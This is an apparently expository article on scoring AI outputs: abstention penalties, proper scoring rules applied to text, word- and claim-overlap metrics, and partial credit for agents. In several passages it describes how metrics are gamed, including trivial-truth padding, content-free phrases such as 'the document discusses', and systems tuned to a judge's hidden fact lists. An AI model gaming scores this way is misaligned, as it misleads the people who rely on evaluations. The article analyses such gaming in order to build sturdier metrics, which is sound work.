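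The article also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the prompt didn't state a scoring rule, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the method, but a score that subtracts one point per error rises from 0.43 to 0.52. All four models showed the same pattern. Since the penalty favoured the method even when the prompt didn't mention a penalty, this result supports penalizing errors more than stating the penalty. The better evidence for stating it is that GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored much higher when the prompt included the rule.

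### Asking for probabilities

A threshold shows only whether a system's confidence is above or below t. To learn more, an evaluator can ask for a probability and score it with a proper scoring rule, under which a system gets its highest expected score by reporting its actual confidence.

The Brier score has this property. For a yes-or-no question, let x be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no, and let r be the reported probability of yes. Written so that higher is better, the score is 1 − (r − x)². A system that believes the probability is p expects a score of:

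1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = p. Any other report lowers the expected score.

A linear score, 1 − |r − x|, seems just as reasonable but isn't proper. Its expected value is (1 − p) + r(2p − 1), which keeps rising with r whenever p is above one half. A system that is 70% sure should then claim to be certain:

| Report, when the true belief is 0.7 | Expected Brier score | Expected linear score |
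|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as honesty. A system that honestly reports a probability p has an expected score of 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises as the system becomes more certain in either direction. But a system that always reports 0.5 still gets 0.75, so evaluators need a no-skill baseline here too.

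The guarantee applies to the average score, but a developer may care more about finishing first. Suppose two systems both estimate a 70% chance that the answer to a single question is yes. If one reports 0.70 and the other 0.71, the second wins whenever the answer is yes, which is 70% of the time. On a benchmark with thousands of such questions, this small exaggeration gives almost no advantage.

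A scoring rule can also be proper for a belief other than the one users care about. Users want to know whether an answer is true, but developers often fine-tune language models with a logarithmic score, which is proper for predictions of the next word. Wu and Hartline (2024) observe in *Elicitation GPT* that this kind of training can score "I don't know" below an incorrect answer simply because the phrase is rare in the data.

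### Turning text into answers to fixed questions

Wu and Hartline developed a way to apply proper scoring rules to text. They tested it on university courses in which students review each other's homework, with the instructor's review as the reference. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of several submissions to one homework problem and lists the points they raise, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct.
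2. For each instructor review, the model records whether it agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it. The share that agree is the prior, the probability that someone who hasn't read a particular submission should give to that point.
3. The model records a student's review in the same way.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's answers with the instructor's for the same submission. If the student didn't mention a point, the rule treats this as reporting the prior.

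For example, suppose 20% of the submissions have a correct base case. Under the V-shaped rule, one of the rules that suit this method, a student who says nothing about the base case gets 0.5. Calling it correct earns 1 if that is true and 0.375 if it isn't. Calling it incorrect earns 0.625 if that is true and 0 if it isn't.

A student who hasn't read the submission has an expected score of 0.5 whether they call the base case correct (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375) or incorrect (0.8 × 0.625), so guessing is no better than silence. A student who has read it and knows the answer averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7. Correct statements that were unlikely under the prior earn the most, so repeating what is true of most submissions earns little.

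A proper scoring rule can still reward trivial points. For example, a student can honestly comment on a submission's length with almost no effort, and a plain average over all points would give credit for it. Wu and Hartline therefore also tested versions that group the points by topic and count only the two topics with the most points. They assume that topics with more distinct points take more work to assess, which seems plausible for a proof but could be wrong for other texts.

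In three courses, with 628 reviews by 59 students, the text scores ranked students much as the instructor's marks for their reviews did. The text scores correlated more strongly with overall course grades than the instructor's marks did. Each course had only 12 to 24 students, so a few students could change these correlations considerably.

### What the guarantee assumes

Wu and Hartline prove that their method is proper if the language model reads every text correctly and the writer either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing beyond the prior. The second assumption excludes partial knowledge. In the example above, suppose a quick look at the submission raises a student's estimate that the base case is correct from 20% to 25%. Calling it correct then has an expected score of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.375 = 0.53, which is higher than the score for silence, so the student gains by stating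 as fact something that is probably false. Wu and Hartline argue that their assumption fits homework reviews, where students support their comments with evidence from the submission. It fits a medical diagnosis or a forecast much less well.

The assumption about reading matters more in practice, because language models do misread text. If the model usually takes "not obviously wrong" to mean "wrong", an honest writer loses points and learns to phrase things differently. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a weaker condition. Honest reports remain the best choice if the model reads the reference correctly and misreads the writer's position on any point less than half the time.

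A narrower guarantee holds even if the model reads badly. A writer who knows nothing about the particular submission can't beat "I don't know" on average, even with text written to trick the model. The model turns the text into a set of answers without access to the reference, and no fixed set of answers beats the prior on average. The guarantee doesn't cover a writer who has read the submission and also knows which phrases the model misreads. An ordinary model judge, which reads the response and the reference side by side, doesn't provide this guarantee at all.

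### Fitting a proper rule to human scores

A proper scoring rule, under which an honest report has the highest expected score, can still produce scores that make little sense to people, for instance by giving spelling as much weight as the correctness of a proof. Lu and colleagues addressed this by searching for the proper rule closest to the instructor's marks. Each point on the list has six adjustable values, one for each combination of the student's answer (agree, disagree or silent) and the truth. An optimizer sets these values to minimize the squared difference from the instructor's marks while keeping honesty the best strategy.

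On 516 reviews from two of the same courses, the fitted scores correlated with the instructor's marks at 0.717, compared with 0.294 for an unfitted proper rule and 0.554 for a model judge that compared the reviews directly. The fitted values were also easy to interpret, with little weight on comments about clarity and more on comments about whether the solution was correct.

The comparison probably overstates how well the fitted rule works. The 22 assignments had about 23 reviews each, which is few for fitting six values per point, so some of the high correlation may come from quirks of these reviews. The model judge wasn't fitted to the instructor's marks. The unfitted rule was also at a disadvantage because it wasn't designed to predict anyone's marks.

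### Testing text metrics for manipulation

Agreement with human scores is weak evidence of how a metric responds when a writer tries to exploit it. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) tests metrics for both on seven data sets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. A metric should correlate with human ratings, which four of the data sets include. Its score should fall when someone removes information, for example by deleting every other sentence or reversing the verdict of a review. The score shouldn't rise when someone adds empty sentences, rephrases the text or exaggerates its claims.

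Besides model judges, they tested metrics based on mutual information, which measures how much information a response gives about the reference. Rewriting a response without learning anything more about the task can't increase its mutual information with the reference. In practice the metrics only estimate mutual information, and if the estimate can be wrong by up to ε, a manipulation could still gain up to 2ε. These metrics aren't proper scoring rules, because nobody reports a probability and the reference is just another text.

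The most successful metric, which was new, splits the reference into claims and uses a language model to check whether the response supports each one. It then does the same with a reference from an unrelated task and subtracts the second result from the first. Generic praise that would fit any paper supports claims in both references, so it largely cancels out.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Missed degradations (of 37) | Successful manipulations (of 30) |
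|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM (compares word probabilities) | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI (compares whole texts) | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| New metric (compares claims) | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

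The judges agree best with people but are also the easiest to manipulate. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review raised the scores GPT-4o-mini gave on all three peer-review data sets. The scores GPT-5-mini gave to medical answers rose by about one standard deviation when a model rewrote the answers using only weak context, such as the question itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 could be manipulated as a judge, but the metrics that used it to compare texts resisted every attempt, so Xu and colleagues attribute this resistance to the metrics' design rather than the model.

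Resistance to manipulation is of little use unless a metric also detects real losses in quality. A metric that gave every text the same score would pass all 30 manipulation tests and fail all 37 degradation tests. TVD-MI tends toward this pattern, whereas the new metric missed only three of the 37 degradations, which shows that it responds to content. The new metric's weaker correlation with human ratings is still a serious drawback for anyone choosing between two good systems.

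Some of the judges' failures are also debatable. The rephrasing test let a model reorganize a review as long as it added no facts, and a reader might reasonably prefer the result. Claiming that a decent method is groundbreaking is harder to defend. The tests used a fixed list of manipulations, so they can't show how well the new metric would resist someone who kept searching for a weakness.

### What an error costs

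Someone has to choose the threshold t for the confidence-threshold penalty. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 article, so a model that abstains well when a prompt states t may still misjudge when to abstain on an ordinary question. A wrong capacity limit for an elevator does more harm than an invented expansion of an acronym. To test whether a model recognizes such differences without being told, evaluators would need a hidden penalty that varies with the question, and they would have to agree on how much harm each error does.

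Penalties can also make systems too cautious. With t = 0.9, a system that answers every question and is right 85% of the time scores 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5, while one that never answers scores 0. That ranking is correct if an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. But the system that never answers is useless to a student who can check each answer in a textbook. A single score that combines errors and abstentions doesn't show how many questions each system answered, so evaluators should report that too.

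A penalty also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly rejects a correct answer, the system loses 1 point under ordinary accuracy but 4 points when the penalty for an error is 3, because its score falls from 1 to −3. If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers, a system that is 80% sure of an answer has only a 72% chance of being marked right, so it would score higher on average by abstaining, even though its confidence is above the stated threshold of 75%.

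Three categories are also too few for many answers. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful and honest reply to a question about a birthday, but a grader must mark it as right, wrong or an abstention. If any falsehood makes a whole text wrong, a biography with one false date gets the same mark as one with ten. Kalai and colleagues accept that this is a simplification, and in the 2025 paper they say it would be natural to count degrees of error in longer texts.

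Users can reasonably prefer different systems even when they agree on every fact. Without a stated rule, Gemini 3 Pro got about 71% of the SimpleQA questions right and 28% wrong, while the version that checked its answers got 61% right and 9% wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, their scores are 0.71 − 0.28L and 0.61 − 0.09L, which are equal when L is about 0.5. The version that checked its answers is better for users who would deduct more than that for an error, and the original is better for the rest. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions lets each user make this calculation.

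## Does free text have a measure of overlap?

Counting right, wrong and unanswered questions works only if every answer falls into one of those groups. A paragraph of medical advice often doesn't, so an evaluator may want to measure how much of it agrees with a reference answer. Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap between two boxes in a photograph by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Researchers have tried to measure overlap between texts by comparing characters, words, meanings and claims.

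IoU works because of three conditions that text does not meet. The predicted box and the reference box lie in the same photograph, so a pixel in one box is either inside the other or outside it. Every pixel counts the same, and anyone can count the pixels without knowing what the picture shows.

### One missing word

Suppose the reference answer is "The patient should not take aspirin" and a system writes "The patient should take aspirin". If we ignore capitals and articles, the reference has five words and the answer has four, all of which appear in the reference. Dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both sentences gives 4/5, or 0.80. This is the Jaccard overlap, which is IoU for sets of words. At the 0.5 threshold PASCAL VOC used for boxes, the dangerous advice would count as a match.

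Another system writes "Aspirin is contraindicated for this patient", which is correct. The answer and the reference contain nine different words between them and share only "aspirin" and "patient", so the overlap is 0.22 and the answer fails.

The paraphrase shows that two texts can agree without sharing words, so words don't give texts a common space as pixels do for boxes. Words also differ in importance, since the missing "not" reverses the advice but counts no more than "patient" in a word count. An evaluator can avoid both problems by counting statements instead, but then someone has to interpret the text to decide where each statement begins and ends, so the text's measured size depends on that interpretation.

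### Shared words and phrases

Token F1 is a common score for short answers. *Video-R4* (2025) uses it for questions about text in videos and describes it as treating the answer and the reference as bags of tokens, so word order doesn't matter. If there are several references, the best match counts.

token F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The dangerous advice gets an F1 of 8/9 (0.89), and the correct paraphrase gets 4/11 (0.36). A system that repeats the question "Should the patient take aspirin?" also gets 0.89, without using any information about the patient. When no word repeats, F1 equals 2J ÷ (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard overlap, so the two measures rank answers in the same order.

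ROUGE, a family of scores designed for summaries, compares the single words, word pairs or longer runs in an answer with those in a reference. Its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words, the F1 version of the score is 2L ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference). BLEU comes from machine translation. The survey *Deep Learning based Visually Rich Document Content Understanding* (2024) describes it as comparing n-grams, which are runs of n words. For each length, usually from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of the answer's runs that also appear in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares and multiplies it by a penalty if the answer is shorter than the reference.

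| Score | "should take aspirin" (wrong) | "is contraindicated" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Token F1 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| BLEU, runs of one and two words | 0.64 | 0 |
| Edit distance with a cut-off (ANLS) | 0.87 | 0 |

Taking word order into account lowers the paraphrase's score further, because "aspirin" and "patient" appear in the opposite order. BLEU with runs of up to four words gives both answers zero, since neither shares three consecutive words with the reference. This test is partly unfair to BLEU, which is meant for large collections of translations, where such accidents average out.

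### Edit distance with a cut-off

The last row of the table comes from a score with a more modest purpose. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) introduced average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS) for questions about writing in photographs, such as the name on a shop sign. A system may find the right sign but misread a letter, and exact match would then give it nothing. ANLS starts from the edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must add, delete or replace to turn the answer into the reference. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026) gives the formula in this form:

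d = edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

score = 1 − d if d is below 0.5, otherwise 0

For each question, the evaluator takes the best score over all reference answers, then averages these scores over the questions. The cut-off serves the same purpose as an overlap threshold for boxes. If more than half of the characters are wrong, the system has probably read the wrong sign, and the letters that match are a coincidence.

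The score works well for misread letters. "Canbera" gets 0.88 when the reference is "Canberra". But an invoice total of "£1,750" gets 0.83 when the reference is "£1,250", because only one of six characters is wrong. *Keep Images in Sight* cautions that ANLS gives credit for partial transcription, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more exact answers.

Extra words are a bigger problem, because the similarity cannot exceed the length of the shorter text divided by the length of the longer one. If the reference is "Canberra" (8 characters) and the answer is "The capital is Canberra" (23 characters), the similarity is 0.35 and the score is zero. Any answer more than twice as long as the reference gets zero, even if it contains the reference word for word. Evaluators can reduce this problem by extracting the final answer before scoring.

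ANLS stops working with paragraph-length answers. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) applied it to a benchmark whose English reference answers have a median length of 264 characters. Across 13 test conditions, ANLS stayed between 0.0 and 8.7 out of 100, while a judge's scores for the same answers ranged from 37 to 92. The judge gave Qwen3.5-27B 91.8 and Gemma-3-12B 39.5, but their ANLS scores were 0.0 and 1.3. Removing the cut-off left the ranking reversed, with Qwen at 6.0 and Gemma at 18.0. The main fault is that two good answers of that length rarely share enough characters in the same order.

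### Similarity of meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and is trained so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The similarity is 1 when the vectors a and b point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An evaluator picks a threshold above which an answer counts as a match. This lets the evaluator accept "feline" for "cat", which a count of shared words can't do. However, sentences with related meanings can contradict each other. The two sentences about taking and not taking aspirin concern the same patient, drug and decision, so their vectors may well be close. The similarity also doesn't show which part of an answer is wrong, whereas with a measure of overlap the evaluator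 can at least see which words or pixels don't match.

Much can depend on the text match even when image regions have an exact IoU. For example, in *Zero-guidance Segmentation Using Zero Segment Labels*, Rewatbowornwong, Chatthee and colleagues (2023) built a system that divides a photograph into regions and names each one in its own words. The test set has fixed labels, which may not include a correct name such as "kitten". Before calculating IoU, they therefore had to replace each name with a label from the test set and check whether the replacement was acceptable.

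In one version, they chose the label whose embedding was closest to the embedding of the region. People then rated how well the label fitted, from 0 for incorrect to 3 for correct. The average IoU was 14.2% when only a rating of 3 counted, 20.9% when labels that were too general or too specific also counted, and 22.7% when partly correct labels did too. Loosening the criterion thus raised the score by 60% with no change in the system's output. When they matched names to labels by text alone, with a fixed similarity threshold, the IoU was 11.2%, compared with 19.3% for matching by region. Text alone gives too little context for a name like "leg", which could belong to any animal in the test set.

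Some errors remained at every threshold. In one photograph, the system divided a building into "roof" and "pub", both correct. The matching step then mapped "pub" to "sign", so that region no longer counted toward "building".

### Moving the threshold

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, tested the choice of threshold directly, in a study from September 2026. They gave language models two accounts of the same event or topic, such as two reviews of a paper. The models had to extract the pairs of clauses that agree, the pairs that conflict, and the clauses found in only one account. An extracted clause counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score against a reference clause reached 0.60. For pairs, both clauses had to reach it. Hossain and Karmaker then repeated the evaluation with stricter thresholds for the best prompted model, Gemma-4-31B, and the best model they had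 trained on the task, a version of Qwen-3-8B. The last three columns give the F1 score in percent at each threshold:

| Clauses to extract | Model | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing pairs | Gemma-4-31B | 61.13 | 58.27 | 56.07 |
| Agreeing pairs | Trained Qwen-3-8B | 59.98 | 56.08 | 54.24 |
| Conflicting pairs | Gemma-4-31B | 48.58 | 46.53 | 44.78 |
| Conflicting pairs | Trained Qwen-3-8B | 50.82 | 48.33 | 46.61 |
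| Only in account A | Gemma-4-31B | 75.55 | 74.22 | 72.63 |
| Only in account A | Trained Qwen-3-8B | 79.31 | 77.69 | 76.14 |
| Only in account B | Gemma-4-31B | 76.75 | 75.44 | 74.03 |
| Only in account B | Trained Qwen-3-8B | 81.49 | 79.97 | 78.74 |

Every score falls as the threshold rises, by 2.7 to 5.7 points in total, but the order of the two models never changes. Gemma is better at finding agreeing pairs, and the trained Qwen model is better at everything else. This is good evidence that the comparison doesn't depend on the threshold, but the task is a favourable case because it asks for clauses copied verbatim from the two accounts, so a correct answer nearly always resembles the reference closely. If models could use their own words, many more correct answers would lie near the threshold.

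A stricter threshold doesn't reliably catch reversed meanings either. ROUGE normally keeps "the", and when it does, the two aspirin sentences score 10/11, or 0.91, on ROUGE-L and pass at all three thresholds.

### Counting claims

Splitting a text into claims comes closer to what evaluators want to compare. FActScore, the best-known score of this kind, was designed for biographies written by language models. One model splits the biography into short claims, and another checks each of them against Wikipedia. The score is a precision:

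precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

To measure what the answer leaves out, evaluators need a list of facts that it should contain. Researchers who evaluate reports written from retrieved documents call these facts nuggets, and the score is a recall:

recall = required facts the answer covers ÷ all required facts

Suppose a leaflet about aspirin should contain five facts. A system writes one with eight claims. Six are true, and together they cover three of the five facts. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67.

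This resembles the F1 for boxes or spam messages, but its precision and recall count different things. Precision uses the six correct claims and recall uses the three covered facts, because some true claims aren't on the list and a single claim can cover two facts. IoU needs a single intersection, which an evaluator can create by pairing each claim with at most one required fact, as Hossain and Karmaker do for clauses, starting with the most similar pair. With three pairs, the IoU is 3 ÷ (8 + 5 − 3) = 0.30. But the three other true claims now lower the score, as background does in a box that is too large. Whether a true statement outside the reference should help, hurt or make no difference depends on what the leaflet is for.

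The list of required facts is also a matter of judgment. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) compared lists written by people with lists generated by language models by scoring the same reports against both. Its own generated lists gave recall scores close to those from the human lists. Lists from another method, GINGER, gave consistently higher scores, which makes it harder to tell strong systems from the best ones.

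### How the split changes the count

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "He is a highly motivated individual with excellent communication and interpersonal skills." One can split this into two claims, one about his motivation and one about his skills, or into three by separating communication from interpersonal skills. Suppose he is motivated and communicates well but has poor interpersonal skills. Precision is then 1/2 with two claims, because the combined claim about his skills is false, and 2/3 with three.

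Claims can also contain one another. Another of their examples is the statement that Michael Collins was the command module pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969. A model could extract the whole statement, the statement without the year, the claim that he was a command module pilot, and the claim that he was a pilot. If a biography gives the year as 1968, only the first is false. Precision is 3/4 if all four count, 0 if only the full statement counts, and 1 if only the last one does.

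On ordinary text, these differences may largely average out. Jiang and colleagues scored the same biographies with FActScore's own splitting method and with one that aims for smaller claims, and the averages were 54.0% and 53.9%. On biographies deliberately filled with trivial statements, however, they were 83.0% and 75.9%. Evaluators comparing similar systems may therefore be able to ignore the choice of method, but it matters more when a system writes unusually, which is likely if it is gaming the score.

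### True statements that add nothing

Adding true claims to a text raises its precision, the share of its claims that are supported, whereas enlarging a box beyond its object lowers its IoU. If k of an answer's n claims are supported, adding r trivial truths changes its precision to (k + r) ÷ (n + r). With five of ten claims supported, ten trivial truths raise precision from 0.50 to 0.75. Jiang and colleagues observe that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by stating ten times that he is a human.

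They taught two models to do this. Starting from a handful of examples written by hand, they generated biographies that were either full of trivial statements or repetitive, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B and the much older GPT-2 on them. The repetitive style also included listing the alternatives when a fact was uncertain. The last column shows the scores after a repair they call Core:

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
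|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 can outscore a far more capable model's ordinary biographies by writing almost nothing of substance. Repetition didn't help GPT-2, probably because repeating a fact raises the score only if the fact is correct. The gains were smaller where ordinary answers already scored well. On culture and entertainment, trivial text raised the score from 81.5% to 88.7%, and on medical questions, scored with a related method called SAFE, it made almost no difference. Because the researchers taught the trick with examples, the experiment doesn't show whether a model would discover it on its own.

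In another test, they took supported claims from ordinary biographies and made each one false with probability one half. They then merged the claims into a new text and added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough of these added sentences, the corrupted biographies got a higher FActScore than the clean ones.

Core works between splitting and checking. It chooses which claims to count in such a way that none of them implies another, so ten versions of the same statement count once. It also gives each claim a weight that grows with how surprising the claim is:

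weight = −log P(claim | trivial statements)

The evaluator or a language model writes the trivial statements, which hold for anyone in the domain, such as "this person exists". Another model estimates the probability P. Core leaves out any claim that follows from the trivial statements, then picks the compatible set of remaining claims with the greatest total weight. The weights also reduce the credit for guessing. A text that says a coin landed both heads and tails contains one true claim and one false one, so its precision is 50%. Core selects the combined claim because it is more surprising than either part, and since that claim is false, the text gets 0.

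With Core, the padded biographies no longer beat clean ones, and ordinary biographies lose only a few points. Ordinary answers to the medical questions lost more, falling from 83.4% to 71.3%. The adjusted score also no longer measures truth alone. A text of harmless platitudes can score close to zero, about the same as a text of falsehoods, so a reader who sees only the number can't tell them apart. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core can't stop every manipulation and depends on the models that judge whether one claim implies another. They tested how it responded to bad text but didn't compare its scores to human ones. Xu and colleagues' metric also removes credit for statements that fit anything, by subtracting the support a text gives to an unrelated reference.

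Scoring recall as well as precision limits the gain from padding without any such mechanism, though padding still helps a little. If the answer with five supported claims out of ten also covered half of the required facts, its F1 would be 0.50. Adding ten trivial true claims would raise it to 0.60, and no amount of padding could raise it above 0.67 while recall stayed at one half.

Recall has its own weakness, since a system that knows the required facts can write them all down. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, modified a report-writing system called Crucible to suit the model judge. It scored nearly perfectly when it had the required facts or the judge's instructions, or could predict them. Prediction is more worrying because it doesn't require a leak. *DoGMaTiQ* found signs of this among ten systems that used Crucible. One variant of its automatically written fact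 lists gave some of these systems highly inflated scores. The main version avoided this by tying each fact to a source document and using a model from a different family to write the list.

### Phrases without content

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, raised the scores of summaries with phrases that state nothing about the subject. They studied metrics that measure whether a summary is consistent with its source document. Most were models trained to score such pairs of texts, or were built on models trained to recognize when one sentence implies another. To find phrases, they collected the summaries that each metric scored highest and looked for pairs of words that were unusually common in them, which led them to "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence claiming that the summary follows from the document.

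On four of the six metrics, the phrases alone scored over 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries. Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting its factual errors. In an example the researchers picked for its effect, MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has a "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 after they added "The document discusses." The gains were often larger than the score gap between summaries by strong models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller models. Most of the metrics also scored inconsistent summaries higher when the researchers added a random sentence from the source, another form of padding with true claims.

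The phrases hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores when it was prompted to judge consistency directly. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, raised the same model's scores by adding meaningless sentences to peer reviews. The tasks differ, since a judge of overall quality may treat extra sentences as a sign of thoroughness, while a judge of consistency only has to recognize that they contradict nothing. Ramprasad and Wallace also chose their phrases from patterns common to all the metrics and didn't search for ones that would fool this judge in particular.

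However, the prompted judge also sometimes relied on what it had learned in training instead of the source document when the document contained false statements. In 3.1% of cases, it rated a true summary that the document didn't support above a false summary that the document did support. When the document was accurate, it rated the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. An evaluator checking whether a summary is faithful to a novel or a disputed report needs a judge that can score the summary against the text alone.

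### Where overlap does carry over

Some text output meets the conditions that make IoU work. When a search system retrieves passages from a document, each word has a fixed position, so a retrieved word is either in the relevant passage or outside it. *Enhancing Domain-Specific Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jadon, Patil and Kumar, 2025) uses IoU in this setting. If the relevant passage has 100 tokens and the system retrieves 200, of which 70 are relevant, recall is 0.70, precision is 0.35 and IoU is 70 ÷ (200 + 100 − 70) = 0.30.

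Intersection over union (IoU) is a sound measure for text retrieval, but thresholds from computer vision don't transfer. In one test on biomedical abstracts, the smallest chunks had an average IoU of only 0.063, with a recall of 0.72. The largest chunks had a recall of 0.81 but an IoU of 0.022, because they brought in more irrelevant text. A language model that can ignore irrelevant text may do better with the larger chunks, so a higher IoU doesn't necessarily mean more useful retrieval.

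Quotations work the same way if the evaluator compares their positions in the source. Two passages that both contain "should take aspirin" but come from different pages then don't overlap. Comparing only the words would count the shared phrase as overlap.

Overlap between lists can be measured in items instead of pixels. *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (2023) scores questions with several answers using a version of ANLS that earlier researchers had extended to lists. It uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of answers and references with the highest total similarity, so the order of the list doesn't matter and duplicate answers can't be matched to the same reference. *BoundingDocs* (2025) uses a further extension, ANLS*, which can also score structured records such as the line items on an invoice. The paper separately reports how often a model's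 output wasn't valid JSON, a standard format for such records, which distinguishes formatting failures from reading errors. For amounts and dates, an exact match within each field would be safer than edit distance, since one wrong digit can change a payment.

Names of people, places and organizations also make natural units once an evaluator has decided which spellings count as the same entity. The 2024 survey of document understanding describes a partial-match score for cases where finding at least one key entity is enough. A system could satisfy this rule by listing every name in the document, so evaluators also need a precision score or a limit on the number of names.

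### Measurement or judgment

Defenders of claim overlap can point out that boxes involve judgment too. Someone has to decide where a dog ends and its shadow begins, and whether "kitten" is an acceptable label for a cat. People also seem to agree well on which statements in two texts correspond. Three annotators checked a sample of the clauses and pairs in Hossain and Karmaker's benchmark, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was between 0.88 and 0.95 for every category. The two methods of splitting biographies gave almost the same average. If people agree on the matches and the splitting method hardly affects the result, claims work much like a unit of measurement. Readers can also inspect each small decision behind a claim-overlap score, which they can't do with a judge's overall mark.

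The opposing argument is that a language model makes every decision in the process. It chooses the claims, decides which ones correspond and often writes the list of required facts, and none of these choices are visible in the final fraction. The annotators' agreement was measured on clauses and pairs that models had already proposed, and judging those is easier than finding them in a whole text. Hossain and Karmaker found the same gap in language models. Even small models could often tell whether two given sentences agreed, but the best model without special training reached an F1 of only 61% when it had to find the agreeing pairs itself. A more basic problem is that a writer can change how many claims a text contains by repeating, splitting or padding its statements, while a detector can't change the size of the pixels used to measure overlap in an image.

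The sceptics have the stronger argument wherever developers have a reason to raise a system's score, because the agreement found on ordinary text doesn't hold on padded text. The defenders' evidence is reasonably good for comparing systems that weren't built or trained to score well on the metric. Evaluators can make claim scores more like measurements by fixing the list of required facts in advance, keeping it secret, and checking a sample of the matches by hand. They can also split the text into claims using a second method and see whether the ranking changes.

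Claim matching can score the aspirin example correctly, which none of the formulas based on words or characters can do. If the model interprets both sentences correctly, it gives the paraphrase full credit and the dangerous advice none. But these scores depend on the model's judgment of what the sentences mean, so they need the same checks against human graders as rubric scores.

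## Should an agent get credit for an unfinished task?

An agent's work often leaves results that are easier to check than a paragraph of text. If a clinic asks an agent to move an appointment from Monday to Thursday and tell the patient, an evaluator can check the calendar and the outbox. But the evaluator still has to decide how much credit to give an agent that moved the appointment but never wrote to the patient.

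### Grading the steps

Suppose the designer of this test expects the agent to open the booking, change the date, save the change and email the patient. An evaluator could record a person doing this and count how many of the agent's actions match the recording. Tests built on stored web pages, where clicks have no real effect, often work this way. But an agent could instead open the Monday booking, cancel it, create a new one for Thursday and email the patient. Only the first and last actions match, so the agent would get 2 out of 4 despite completing the task.

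Evaluators can instead list subgoals and ignore the actions in between. *AgentBoard* (2024) introduced a "progress rate", which tracks how many subgoals an agent has reached and keeps the highest value from any point in the run. An agent that takes a route the evaluators didn't foresee may miss a subgoal. For example, if a subgoal requires the date of the original booking to change, an agent that cancels and rebooks misses it. Because the highest value counts, an agent that moves the appointment to Thursday and then accidentally moves it back keeps its credit.

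A third method gives each checkpoint a number of points and adds a bonus for finishing. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company with 175 tasks, internal websites and colleagues played by a language model. Their partial score is:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passes, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns 90% of a task's points without finishing it gets a score of 0.45, while one that finishes gets 1. The best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%. These two figures are close because the formula halves the credit for unfinished work. Gemini's average share of the points was 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3%, so it earned about 26% of the points on tasks it didn't finish. Some checkpoints are based on files and websites, and others on the agent's browsing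 history or actions. An agent that completes a step in a way the task's designers didn't foresee can fail the second kind, even though it would pass the first.

The fourth method scores only the state the agent leaves behind. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, checks the final state of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints, which the agent can meet in any order. The agent that cancelled and rebooked would get full credit, unless a checkpoint required the old booking number.

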